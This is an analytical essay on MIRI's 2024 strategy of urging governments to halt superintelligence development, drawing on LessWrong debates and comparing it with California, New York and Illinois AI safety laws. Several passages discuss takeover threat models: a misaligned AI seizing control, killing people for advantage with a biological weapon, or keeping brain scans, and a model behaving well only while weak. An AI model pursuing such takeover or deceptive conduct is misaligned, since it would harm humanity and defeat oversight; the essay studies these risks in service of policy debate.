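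Fear of war is a more promising motive. A reader pointed out that governments have limited nuclear weapons to a few countries, and suggested that MIRI approach military analysts, who already take such dangers seriously. The nuclear powers had selfish reasons to stop the bomb from spreading, and didn't need to believe it would kill everyone. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let them keep their own weapons, and another reader noted that the number of warheads began to fall only as the Cold War was ending. A similar bargain on AI might hold back weaker countries while the strongest ones kept racing.

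If two governments can each build superintelligence, and both think the winner will dominate the loser, each has a reason to build it whether or not the other does. Each will then be tempted to cheat on any agreement to hold back. If both instead believe that everyone dies whoever builds it, neither expects to gain by cheating, and each has a reason to stop its own laboratories as well as its rival's. This may be the best defence of Duleba's insistence on that particular belief, though she did not make the argument herself.

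Even so, her "only if" is too strong as a general rule about drastic treaties. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and a few years later they agreed to end it. They were worried about skin cancer and damaged crops, not extinction. Their task was easier than the halt MIRI wanted, though, because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, while companies and militaries that hope for superintelligence have no obvious substitute for it.

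It is at least as easy to imagine people believing in the danger without halting. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, people worried about extinction from AI had historically dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing the technology down. Yudkowsky had warned about AI for about twenty years before he called for a moratorium. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction also kept building AI. Someone in their position may think that a less careful competitor will build the dangerous system anyway, so it is better to build it first. A national leader could reason the same way, so a halt would require several governments to believe in the danger and each to be confident that the others did too.

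People can also believe AI could kill everyone and still think the risk worth taking. The reader who put the chance of extinction at 10–20% opposed a halt. This reader expected AI to bring longer lives and much greater wealth to people now living, doubted that a pause would make the technology much safer, and feared the concentration of power needed to enforce one. Another reader guessed that most people would accept a 20% chance of death within ten to thirty years for an 80% chance of a longer life and far better technology. Hardly anyone would take that bet if the chance of death were 90%. So convincing policymakers that AI could kill everyone may not be enough to get a halt. They may also have to come close to MIRI's estimate of how likely this is, which most AI researchers do not share.

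Several readers brought up climate change. One observed that a large part of the public rejects it despite abundant evidence, and another that decades of climate warnings have left people too tired to hear about another global danger. Governments that accept the evidence have also been slow to act on it, and worldwide carbon dioxide emissions were still rising in 2024. MIRI could reply that climate change does its damage gradually, and much of it to people far away, while superintelligence would kill the policymaker and everyone the policymaker loves. Duleba probably mentioned children for this reason. But the policymaker would still have to act on an argument about the future, while the companies opposing the law could point to jobs and profits in the present.

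### Agreement between governments, and the off-switch

Duleba wrote little about how governments would reach an agreement, beyond saying that persuading them would be hard and that MIRI still thought it the most viable path. In its newsletter after the strategy came out, MIRI pointed readers to a proposal by Rob Bensinger, who had long handled its communications. Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence. He was arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought the American government should race to build superintelligence. MIRI worked out the terms of a treaty only later.

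The most hostile reader expected a pause to backfire by driving research underground, especially into the military, and handing the lead to countries that ignore international agreements. MIRI's staff told another reader that they wanted governments, militaries and spies to stop as well. If superintelligence kills everyone whichever country builds it, no country benefits from taking the lead. That answers the fear of losing a race, but a secret project could still make a halt fail, and the strategy did not address the technical question of whether inspectors could find one.

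The same reader warned of a "hardware overhang". If manufacturers kept making better chips during a pause, developers would have far more computing power when it ended and could suddenly train much more capable systems. Controls on the chips themselves would reduce this risk but would require a more intrusive agreement.

While MIRI sought support for a halt, it also made what Duleba called a less dramatic request, asking governments and AI companies to install the off-switch Bourgon had described in January. They would plan ahead for a shutdown, set up international controls on computing power that were strong enough to stop any dangerous AI development, and agree on quick procedures for using them.

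A government might want an off-switch without sharing MIRI's beliefs. A minister who puts the risk at 2% can still see the point of being able to stop, just as people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire. One reader, just back from a meeting of a United Nations advisory body on AI, said its interim report already called for the development of "off-switches and other stabilization measures". The reader thought the off-switch was barely inside the Overton window, because the rest of the report assumed that AI would not be a big deal any time soon. The reader had also heard that large technology companies were lobbying against controls on chips.

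This smaller request was consistent with MIRI's rejection of bargaining. Mitch explained in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that the team asked for a halt because it thought one was necessary, not in the hope of settling for compromise regulations. MIRI openly presented the off-switch as preparation for a halt, so an official who agreed to install one would know what MIRI hoped to use it for.

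### What the extra time was for

One reader was puzzled about which policy MIRI wanted in practice. The language about computing power suggested that governments would track large datacentres and forbid any training run bigger than the biggest so far. But the reader thought algorithms were improving at least as fast as training runs were growing, and that researchers developed most new algorithms in small tests, which the rule would allow. The reader concluded that a cap would less than double the time remaining.

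If both kinds of progress are steady, with larger training runs contributing *s* per year and better algorithms contributing *a*, then freezing the size of training runs removes *s* and multiplies the remaining time by (*s* + *a*)/*a*, or 1 + *s*/*a*. Ten years become twenty if the two contribute equally, and fifteen if algorithms contribute twice as much as larger runs.

Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this in TIME, where he proposed lowering the cap as algorithms improved. That could in principle hold the most capable permitted system at the same level indefinitely, but the cap would get harder to enforce every year. If the first cap allows a training run on 20,000 advanced chips, and algorithms improve so fast that governments have to halve it each year, the limit after ten years is about 20 chips. Inspectors then have to find a single rack of computers instead of enormous datacentres.

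Duleba did not dispute the reader's reasoning, but said it showed why powerful people needed to understand the problem for themselves, so they could write rules that adapted to new conditions. Another reader suggested that a legal limit on what AI systems could do would also remove much of the commercial reason to improve algorithms, and that researchers would lose interest if the work stopped being prestigious. A third proposed closing the laboratories, paying researchers to leave the field and making it illegal to teach or publish technical knowledge about machine learning. This reader thought such measures would buy many decades, but admitted they would sound awful to many people. A halt that had to stop algorithmic progress as well as large training runs could affect universities and ordinary programmers in addition to a few large companies.

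Duleba also told the puzzled reader that MIRI's policy proposals were "an incredible longshot", and that Yudkowsky had more hope in politics than he used to but did not expect political solutions to work. A reader objected that the strategy itself should have included this, since people will judge a desperate attempt differently from a plan that should achieve at least part of its aim. Duleba accepted the point, saying she had linked to the January update, which stated it clearly, but perhaps should have repeated it. "For clarity: we mostly just expect to die," she added, and said that MIRI would keep trying for as long as it could see any way forward.

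Other readers asked what anyone would do with the extra time. One pointed out that if other work must be finished before superintelligence arrives, speeding up that work can help as much as slowing down AI. It is hard to compare the two without knowing what the work is. Duleba's answer was human cognitive enhancement, which Soares and Yudkowsky already favoured. She hoped that even a little extra time might be enough for some form of it to work. Readers mentioned gene editing and the brain implants that the company Neuralink is developing. Soares had suggested another route, whole-brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a human brain.

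In its January update, MIRI had given a practical reason for preferring these projects to more alignment research. Regulators may find it very hard to tell when developers can safely resume work on AI, because they would have to judge whether a technical theory about minds smarter than their own is correct. They could more easily judge whether an enhancement had worked, and a failed attempt would be much less dangerous.

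But enhancement would probably take longer than "a little more time". Children born from edited embryos would need twenty years or more to become researchers, and would then have to solve a problem nobody had yet solved. Treatments for adults would be quicker, but in 2024 nobody had shown that one could make a scientist much more intelligent. MIRI did allow for a long wait elsewhere, writing in a newsletter of stopping frontier development "for a very long time", and Mitch wrote that a halt might have to last decades. If a cap on training runs only extended the time available from ten years to fifteen, the first of those children would still be at school when it ran out.

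## The dispute over saying that everyone will die

MIRI's whole plan depended on officials accepting that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems "will kill everyone, including their children", as Duleba wrote in the strategy. Many of the people who objected to this statement on LessWrong were worried about AI themselves. Some thought it was false, some doubted that MIRI's leaders fully believed it, and others expected that saying it would do harm whether or not it was true.

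### Plain, certain and exaggerated statements

A speaker can omit hedges without claiming certainty, and can claim certainty without exaggerating. Suppose someone thinks a misaligned superintelligence would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, and wants governments to ban building one. They could express this belief in several ways.

| Style | What the person might tell an official | What the official can infer |
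|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "Advanced AI may bring serious risks, and some experts think these include extinction." | Very little, since someone who put the risk at 2% could say the same |
| Unhedged | "If anyone builds this, I expect it to kill everyone. Governments should stop it." | The speaker's conclusion and demand, with some room for error |
| Overstated | "If anyone builds this, nobody has any chance of surviving." | More confidence than the speaker has |

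Adding "I'd put it at 90%" to the unhedged statement would not soften it, because the official would learn from the number how worried to be. The overstated version is an exaggeration only because this speaker has some doubt. Someone who was 99.9% sure could say nearly the same thing sincerely and still be badly wrong. People exaggerate when they claim more than they believe, and they are overconfident when they believe more than the evidence supports. Critics of MIRI's sentence sometimes objected to exaggeration and sometimes to overconfidence.

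Duleba's word "will" falls between the unhedged and the overstated versions. People say that a train will arrive at nine without ruling out a delay, but a listener may hear more certainty in a claim about the end of the world. In the comments on the post, one reader thought it fair to drop "very likely" for brevity if the speaker was 99.99% sure and gave honest estimates whenever the subject came up. Another reader, Ryan, would have allowed it at anything above 75%. A MIRI staff member was stricter and would not say that AI was going to kill everyone by default while giving even a 10% chance to some small future for humanity. By that standard, the person in the example should say "very probably". The staff member added that some colleagues probably had lower estimates of the risk and would not be expected to talk this way.

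The sentence is also conditional, because it describes what happens if someone builds such a system. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Yudkowsky, argues that a superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. In October 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported Soares's view that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, though he did not think the outcome was inevitable. This estimate is compatible with the book's claim because it also depends on whether anyone builds the system and how soon. To use invented numbers, a person who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and 60% sure that someone will build it within ten years, should put the chance of extinction by then at 57%.

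Soares has not paid into his 401(k) retirement account for about a decade. This is fairly good evidence that he believes what he says, though it doesn't bear on whether he is right.

### Whether anyone would be left alive

Ryan, who works full time on reducing the risks of AI, thought MIRI was wrong to say that everyone would die. If a misaligned AI gained full control of the world, he thought there was a 50% chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something at least as bad, but only a 20% chance of human extinction.

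He drew on arguments by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. An AI that controlled the resources of many stars might need less than a millionth of them to keep people alive and happy, so it would only have to care about people very slightly to do so. Another reader compared this to the small share of wealth that humans spend on protecting nature. The AI might also spare people as a kind of bargain with other powerful agents, perhaps including aliens, that want people spared. Ryan thought this extended the ordinary rule that I'll spare you if you would have spared me and I lose little by doing it.

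One reader disagreed, arguing that humans are kind because they evolved to live among equals whose help they needed, whereas an AI that can copy itself may soon need nobody's help. The reader added that humans have killed a great many people despite their kindness. Ryan accepted that a very small amount of concern might not protect anyone during a takeover. If the AI cared about people less than one part in a billion, it would kill them for even a slight advantage, such as weakening its opponents with a biological weapon.

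This disagreement can make people who agree about most things sound far apart. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 50% chance that a misaligned AI will take control. One thinks, like Ryan, that extinction would follow 20% of the time, and the other thinks 95%. They would then put the chance of extinction at 10% and 47.5%. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their questions to AI researchers by counting a permanent and severe loss of human power along with extinction.

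Ryan conceded that the difference should hardly affect the case for preventing a takeover. He still wanted MIRI to correct its message, because sensible listeners would ask whether literally everyone would die. He thought MIRI had not seriously answered the best reasons for doubting it, and that potential allies would have to distance themselves from a claim they could not defend. He suggested that MIRI either talk about the death of a large fraction of humanity or make a proper case that everyone would die.

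He also suspected that MIRI's leaders did not quite believe the claim. Yudkowsky had sometimes mentioned that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. In this scenario, the AI would kill people but keep scans of their brains, from which a buyer might revive them. A MIRI staff member replied that the group would not be comfortable saying that AI would kill everyone if MIRI thought a few people were likely to stay biologically alive. The staff member estimated that there was about a 50% chance that an AI would keep no such scans in the long term, and that even if it did keep them for trade, there was a less than 1% chance that a sale to aliens would lead to a flourishing human civilisation.

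Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, thought most people would consider surviving as a brain scan, at the mercy of whoever owned it, no better than death. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, replied that Ryan had something much better in mind, in which people might keep a solar system or two and live decent lives. Ryan agreed with that description, but stressed that horrible violence was reasonably likely along the way. To a parent, this future is enormously different from one in which every child dies, even if humanity has lost nearly everything else it might have had.

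MIRI's staff therefore had a good answer to the charge of exaggeration, since they did consider such a future extremely unlikely. One of them said MIRI should change its message if it came to expect people to survive, even if the new one was less punchy. Their answer to the charge of overconfidence was weaker. When Ryan asked why an AI would not spend a millionth of its resources on people, he got low estimates in the thread but little argument for them.

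### Weirdness points

One reader suggested saying "AIs might violently takeover the world" instead, which would avoid the problem. Duleba thought this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which brave humans overthrow the robots, whereas she wanted to convey a total loss of control. She could imagine discussing aliens and brain scans in a longer document, but she did not expect her audiences to find the possibility reassuring, and she did not think that going into detail was "a useful way to spend weirdness points".

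Another reader pointed out that Duleba was now saving credibility herself, though she had rejected her advisers' suggestion to do so in the strategy. The reader also accused her of passing over Christiano's argument that an AI might keep people alive because it cared about them a little, when she said that an AI would have better ways to pursue its aims than keeping human bodies alive. Yudkowsky's remark about aliens made matters worse for this reader, because he had said he chose it partly to avoid stranger ideas that he didn't expect people to reason about well. The reader thought a straight shooter would not withhold information for that reason.

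Others defended leaving things out. One appealed to "onion honesty", which allows a speaker to give a simplified outer layer of the truth as long as nobody who looks deeper would be surprised by the omissions. The critic answered that a clever advocate could meet this standard while choosing facts only to win the argument, and that a speaker should intend to inform. A reader with experience of policymakers doubted that the average one would feel deceived, unless the conversation had lasted hours or the policymaker had directly asked whether there were any odd cases in which people survived.

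Simplifying a message differs from softening it, although a speaker may do either to protect a reputation. People soften a message when they replace their conclusion or demand with one the audience will find easier to accept, as when an advocate who expects extinction talks to legislators only about biased hiring software. People simplify when they keep the conclusion and leave out details that would not change what the listener should do. A legislator who learned that a superintelligence might store some brain scans would have no reason to vote differently. But if MIRI thought there was a 30% chance that most people would live on comfortably, many legislators would want to know that, and leaving it out would be exaggerating. Given the estimates its staff reported, MIRI was simplifying.

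The critic was still right about the wording of the strategy, because Duleba could not reasonably dismiss rationing credibility and then do it himself. MIRI could describe its policy more accurately by saying that it risks its credibility to warn of the danger and call for a halt, but not on side issues. That would bring MIRI closer to its advisers than the strategy suggested, because both would accept that credibility is limited and disagree about what is worth risking it for.

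Imprecision also harms MIRI more than it harms most campaigns. In MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode*, Mitch wrote that the institute's writers needed their words "to be understood to mean what they say", so a listener who accepts this will take "everyone" literally.

### Predictions before the end

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, complained that MIRI made few testable predictions. He accepted that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous, but not that this justified putting the probability of extinction above 80%. He argued that a model good enough to justify such confidence should also make distinctive predictions about the years before the disaster. As far as he knew, MIRI had not in twenty years made a major prediction about AI that events had confirmed.

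Another reader thought Yudkowsky's record of predictions was worse than having none. The reader said he had expected a small group to write a program that would improve itself into an AGI, had been dismissive of neural networks, and had played down the importance of computing power. The reader also thought he should have taken more seriously some writers who did better at predicting when AGI would arrive, and added that old thought experiments about disobedient genies had not prepared anyone for language models that mostly do what people ask.

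MIRI's usual reply is that outcomes can be easier to predict than the events leading to them. Soares was still making this argument in 2026, when, as Gioino reported, he compared humanity's position to a game against Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian chess grandmaster. Soares was sure of the result but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. Barnett had objected to an earlier version of this comparison. A chess game has two opposing sides, and everyone agrees on what it means to win. The comparison applies to AI only if humans and AIs will form two sides, the AIs will want to win, and winning will mean killing the losers, which are the claims in dispute.

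Radioactive decay is a cleaner example. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is only one in 2<sup>60</sup>, or about one in a billion billion. Barnett agreed that the end of a process is sometimes the easy part to predict. But he said that scientists in such cases have strong theory and evidence about the outcome, and that he had not seen a comparable argument about the world after AGI.

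Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Barnett credited with detailed forecasts, thought Barnett was misusing the idea of testability. If rival theories predict the same events until it is too late, he argued, the lack of a test is no reason to prefer the optimistic one. He thought it more useful to ask whether people looked for disagreements they could bet on. On that measure, he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who worked on AI risk. He also thought that he and Barnett probably both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

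In 2025 another reader defended Barnett, arguing that theories can differ in how much they risk because one may rule out events that another allows. The reader went back to MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found claims that an AI could earn money or be charismatic, which had held up very well. But if the AI models of 2025 had had no charm at all, that would not have refuted the claim about charisma, because the post gave no date. Soares's remark about the next ten years is better in this respect. If nobody has imposed a halt by late 2036 and people are still alive, that will count against him, though only moderately, since his lower limit for the probability was not far above one half.

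Experiments may also be unable to settle the matter. One reader considered the claim that almost any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it well enough. Researchers could try to test this in a simulated world, but if that world were simple enough to analyse, they could list every way of killing the simulated people and penalise the AI for each one. The real world is too complicated for such a list, so the claim might look false in every test researchers can run and still be true in the real world.

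This argument, like Kokotajlo's, explains why MIRI might be right despite having little evidence to show. Another reader added that a danger can kill people before anyone has rigorous evidence of it. These arguments support taking the possibility of extinction seriously, which Barnett did not oppose. They give much less support to the claim that extinction will happen, because people have little basis for confidence in a theory they can't test early.

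### What apparent progress would do to MIRI's credibility

In a comment under MIRI's January 2024 update, Wei Dai feared that progress on alignment would discredit MIRI. False progress could do as much damage as real progress if most people could not tell the difference, and MIRI might then find that nobody listened when it tried to switch to other arguments about the risks of AI.

The LessWrong user orthonormal replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that if alignment turned out to be much easier than MIRI thought, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects too and give more weight to organisations that had judged the problem correctly. Someone at MIRI who had drafted almost the same reply added that MIRI's public case did not rest entirely on how hard alignment was. In his TED talk and TIME article, Yudkowsky called alignment an unsolved problem without saying exactly how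 hard he thought it was. MIRI's staff also disagreed about the difficulty. Yudkowsky had flatly said that alignment was extremely difficult, but Soares had not, and some of their colleagues were much more optimistic.

MIRI still wanted to keep saying that alignment was difficult, because it believed this and because much else depended on it. The staff member would have been far less enthusiastic about government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

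This is an honourable answer to the possibility of real progress, because MIRI accepts in advance that it would deserve to lose influence. The answer doesn't address false progress. If a company released a model that behaved impeccably for a year, newspapers might conclude that alignment was solved. MIRI's theory allows for such behaviour while a system is still weak, but an official who remembered only that AI "will kill everyone" might reasonably think that MIRI had been wrong.

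MIRI could protect itself by explaining beforehand which kinds of good behaviour it expects from AI even if its warnings are right, and which research results would change its mind. Barnett asked for something similar. Such a list is more useful when the message is blunt, because MIRI would have more to retract than an organisation that had only warned of serious risks.

### Polarisation and doomsday groups

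The reader who had asked about a possible backlash noticed that Duleba had considered officials ignoring MIRI but had said little about whether its bluntness might make things worse. This reader was less pessimistic than MIRI, and so disliked strategies that made both very good and very bad results more likely. A failed campaign can lower humanity's chance of survival by at most one percentage point if that chance is 1%, but by much more if it is 85%.

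Another reader feared that AI would become like other issues in American politics, which people argue about online without changing anyone's mind. A halt needs several governments to cooperate, so opponents might defeat it by persuading just one to refuse. The reader advised MIRI to focus less on raising the average level of fear and more on reducing the number of people who were completely unconcerned. A campaign that terrified people who were already worried and drove sceptics into opposition could raise the average while making an agreement harder to reach. The reader also wanted Bensinger to be the main spokesperson, thinking he would polarise people less than Yudkowsky or perhaps Soares.

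The harshest comparison came from a reader who put the risk of extinction from systems based on language models below 1%. The reader wrote that every movement, including the lunatic ones, believes that people only have to understand its message. The reader said people would lump MIRI with hundreds of other groups that predict the end of the world and demand radical action, and would ridicule it in the same way.

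Someone replied that people do not laugh at those who say nuclear war would end the world. Another reader thought the danger of something smarter than humans was easy to grasp, since few people would feel safe if a more capable alien species arrived. The critic disagreed, arguing that many people believe they are regularly in touch with a superior non-human intelligence, God, and consider it benevolent, while their fear of aliens comes from stories such as *The War of the Worlds*.

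The nuclear comparison helps MIRI less than it seems to, because people who warn about nuclear war can point to Hiroshima and MIRI has no such event. A listener who cannot judge the technical argument therefore has to judge the people making it. MIRI differs from a typical doomsday group in ways a patient listener could notice. It publishes its reasoning, leaves hostile comments up under its own posts and replies to some of them. It also says governments can prevent the disaster and names the measures it wants them to take. But someone who sees thirty seconds of an interview may hear only that everyone is going to die, and the thread offered no evidence about how such a person would react.

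## A comparison: California's AI safety bills and advocacy by compromise

While MIRI was writing its strategy, other people worried about AI were trying compromise, the approach it rejected. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the developers of the most expensive AI models legally responsible for guarding against catastrophes. Its supporters built a coalition, described the bill as moderate and gave up parts of it to reduce opposition.

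### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

Wiener told Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, that the bill grew out of dinners and salons where people from AI labs and startups described the risks they saw. They thought the public was relying too heavily on the companies' non-binding promises. Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. They included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, and Encode Justice, a youth movement founded by teenagers.

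The third, Economic Security California Action, was a progressive nonprofit with no particular interest in extinction. It wanted a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and others who could not afford their own. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that someone apparently made a deal to combine both sets of proposals in one bill. This is the sort of bargaining Duleba meant by "horse-trading".

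The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, would have required developers to send annual certifications to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, and Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* cited the vote in the bill's favour. Industry opposition then grew, and in August Wiener made large concessions. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Action Fund, listed them, usually with the objection each one addressed.

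| Before August | After August | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The state could seek civil penalties before a violation did any harm | Penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | The state might enforce the law too early |
| A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, under a board of nine | Too much bureaucracy |
| Developers give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Developers take "reasonable care" | Nobody can foresee every harm |
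| Developers set out specific tests before training | Developers record specific tests before release | Developers often work out their tests as they go |
| No permanent exemption for people who adapt existing models | Exemption for anyone who spends under $10 million on adapting one | Harm to open-source developers |

The change in the timing of tests matters a good deal if MIRI is right that the danger will begin when someone builds a superintelligence, whether or not a company releases it. But some amendments made the bill stronger. Developers would have to publish their safety plans, auditors would have to follow binding rules, and the state could fine auditors who knowingly misled it.

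The concessions won the bill qualified approval from Anthropic, which said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The company had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger TheZvi, credited it with many of the August changes. Elon Musk's company xAI was also in favour, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. The amended bill passed the Assembly by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. More senators voted against it than had voted against the stricter version in May, but companies and investors had campaigned against the bill in between, and it might have lost more votes without the concessions.

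According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the final bill would still have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to be able to turn off the models they controlled. The shutdown requirement was a small part of the off-switch MIRI wanted, because a company could have stopped its own models but California would not have gained the means to stop the whole industry.

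Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it could give people "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules "based on empirical evidence and science".

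*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* dismisses these reasons, pointing out that nobody on either side had asked for stricter rules on small models. It suggests that Newsom was repaying wealthy technology investors, including Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021, though this is the losing side's guess about his motives. Public opinion was probably not the obstacle, since Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

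### What supporters said about extinction

Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure" in his office's announcement of the final vote, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The dangers it listed were cyberattacks, chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and automated crime. Wiener told the broadcaster KQED that people were already attempting the harms he had in mind, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that none of it was science fiction.

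Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed the extinction statement a year earlier, were almost as restrained. In August 2024, with Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, they sent California's leaders the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They wrote of "catastrophic harm" and called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They also reassured critics that the bill required no licence, left companies to assess their own risks and did not make them strictly liable for a catastrophe.

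By contrast, *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* told readers who already knew the subject that the bill was meant to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. This fits Duleba's complaint that people who agreed with MIRI in private used a milder message in public. It doesn't prove that anyone was insincere, because someone who fears both extinction and an engineered plague can argue, without bringing up extinction, for a law that makes companies test for the plague risk.

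The coalition also attracted people with different concerns. In the final weeks, Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union. The same post quotes Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, who observed that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI.

MIRI took little part in the public fight over the bill. Its *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported briefly and neutrally that the bill had reached the governor and that prediction markets gave it about an even chance of becoming law, but did not ask readers to support it. Soares had been more involved in private, where he urged the people drafting the bill to speak openly about extinction.

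### The laws that followed

The next bill, SB 53, was much weaker than the one Newsom vetoed, although some supporters had warned after the veto that the industry would face a harsher one. Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026.

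SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model before or when they release it. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the law protects whistleblowers. The risks the law covers include a model evading its developer's control and killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

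Wiener had made substantial concessions to get this far. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". He dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million. The law also lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener stressed, creates no new liability for harm.

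*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains the resulting weakness. A company could comply by announcing that it did essentially nothing about these risks because it thought them unimportant. It could also abandon a promise by publishing a new policy.

New York's legislature had passed a more ambitious bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, used language like Wiener's in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), praising California's law as "pro-safety and pro-innovation" and asking New York to follow. Opponents organised in New York too, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

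Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original imposed broad duties without being specific enough, and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. The original would have let the attorney general sue for $10 million to $30 million, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the final version caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

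But New York's law differs from California's in some ways. It will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California had given up. Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

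### Whether politics ground the bills down

MIRI had predicted that most laws meant to keep humanity alive would end up as "ineffective compromises". It was largely right about the compromise. Legislators and governors weakened the California and New York bills, generally after industry pressure, and SB 1047 failed despite large concessions. Even the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which the center's sister organisation had sponsored.

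The record since 2025 is less one-sided, because New York shortened the deadline for incident reports and created an office that can write rules, and Illinois added audits. Ball's advice after the veto of SB 1047 has also held up better than the warnings of a harsher bill. He suggested that supporters split the bill into smaller pieces, and named audits, whistleblower protections and transparency as possible subjects. Audits are now in Illinois law, and the other two are in California law.

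Whether the laws are ineffective depends on what they were for. No version of any of them would have halted frontier development. If the prediction means that a transparency law will not stop superintelligence, this evidence cannot disprove it, because nobody said that one would. Nobody introduced a bill for a halt either, so these states offer no example of a legislature weakening one. But companies that fought so hard against safety plans and fines would presumably fight harder against closure.

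### The case for working from the inside

These laws could provide some of what a later halt would need. A government that wants to stop frontier development must know who is doing it, and California's law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report on each new model. The government also needs officials who can read a technical report and tell a minor fault from the start of a disaster. The new office in New York and the auditors in Illinois should gain that experience over several years. Legal definitions also take time to get right, and California will review each year whether its definition of a frontier developer still makes sense. Whistleblower protection might help expose a secret project. Bourgon asked the Senate in 2023 for a chip registry and safety reports from companies, so MIRI had accepted that such measures were useful.

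Campaigners also need to take part when legislators write a bill's definitions. Someone who opens by saying that every child in the state will die may not be invited back, while the industry's lawyers will still be there. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 essay by Soares, one reader argued that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. The reader could not think of anyone who opposed the bill but would have supported a stronger one, and thought that even the actual bill would have reduced the danger of an AI takeover.

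MIRI may also be overestimating the risk, which would affect the choice of strategy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks ordinary safety rules would cut it by one percentage point and a halt by eight. If the rules have a 50% chance of passing and a campaign for a halt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the expected reduction is 0.5 points for the rules and 0.04 for the campaign, so this person should work on the rules. Someone else might agree about those chances but put the risk at 95%, and think the rules would cut it by 0.1 points and a halt by 80. The expected reduction is then 0.05 points for the rules and 0.4 for the campaign, so this person should work on the campaign.

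Another reader of the essay, starting from a risk estimate of about 25%, feared that a movement to stop AI could leave the world worse off. The reader compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who were sure the Shah had to go but did not foresee what would replace him.

### Soares's case for courage

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the essay by Soares that MIRI published, replied to much of this. Soares used "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, not being rude or claiming certainty. He thought many people in AI policy talked about lesser dangers because they expected those to sound more respectable, and he used SB 1047 as his main example.

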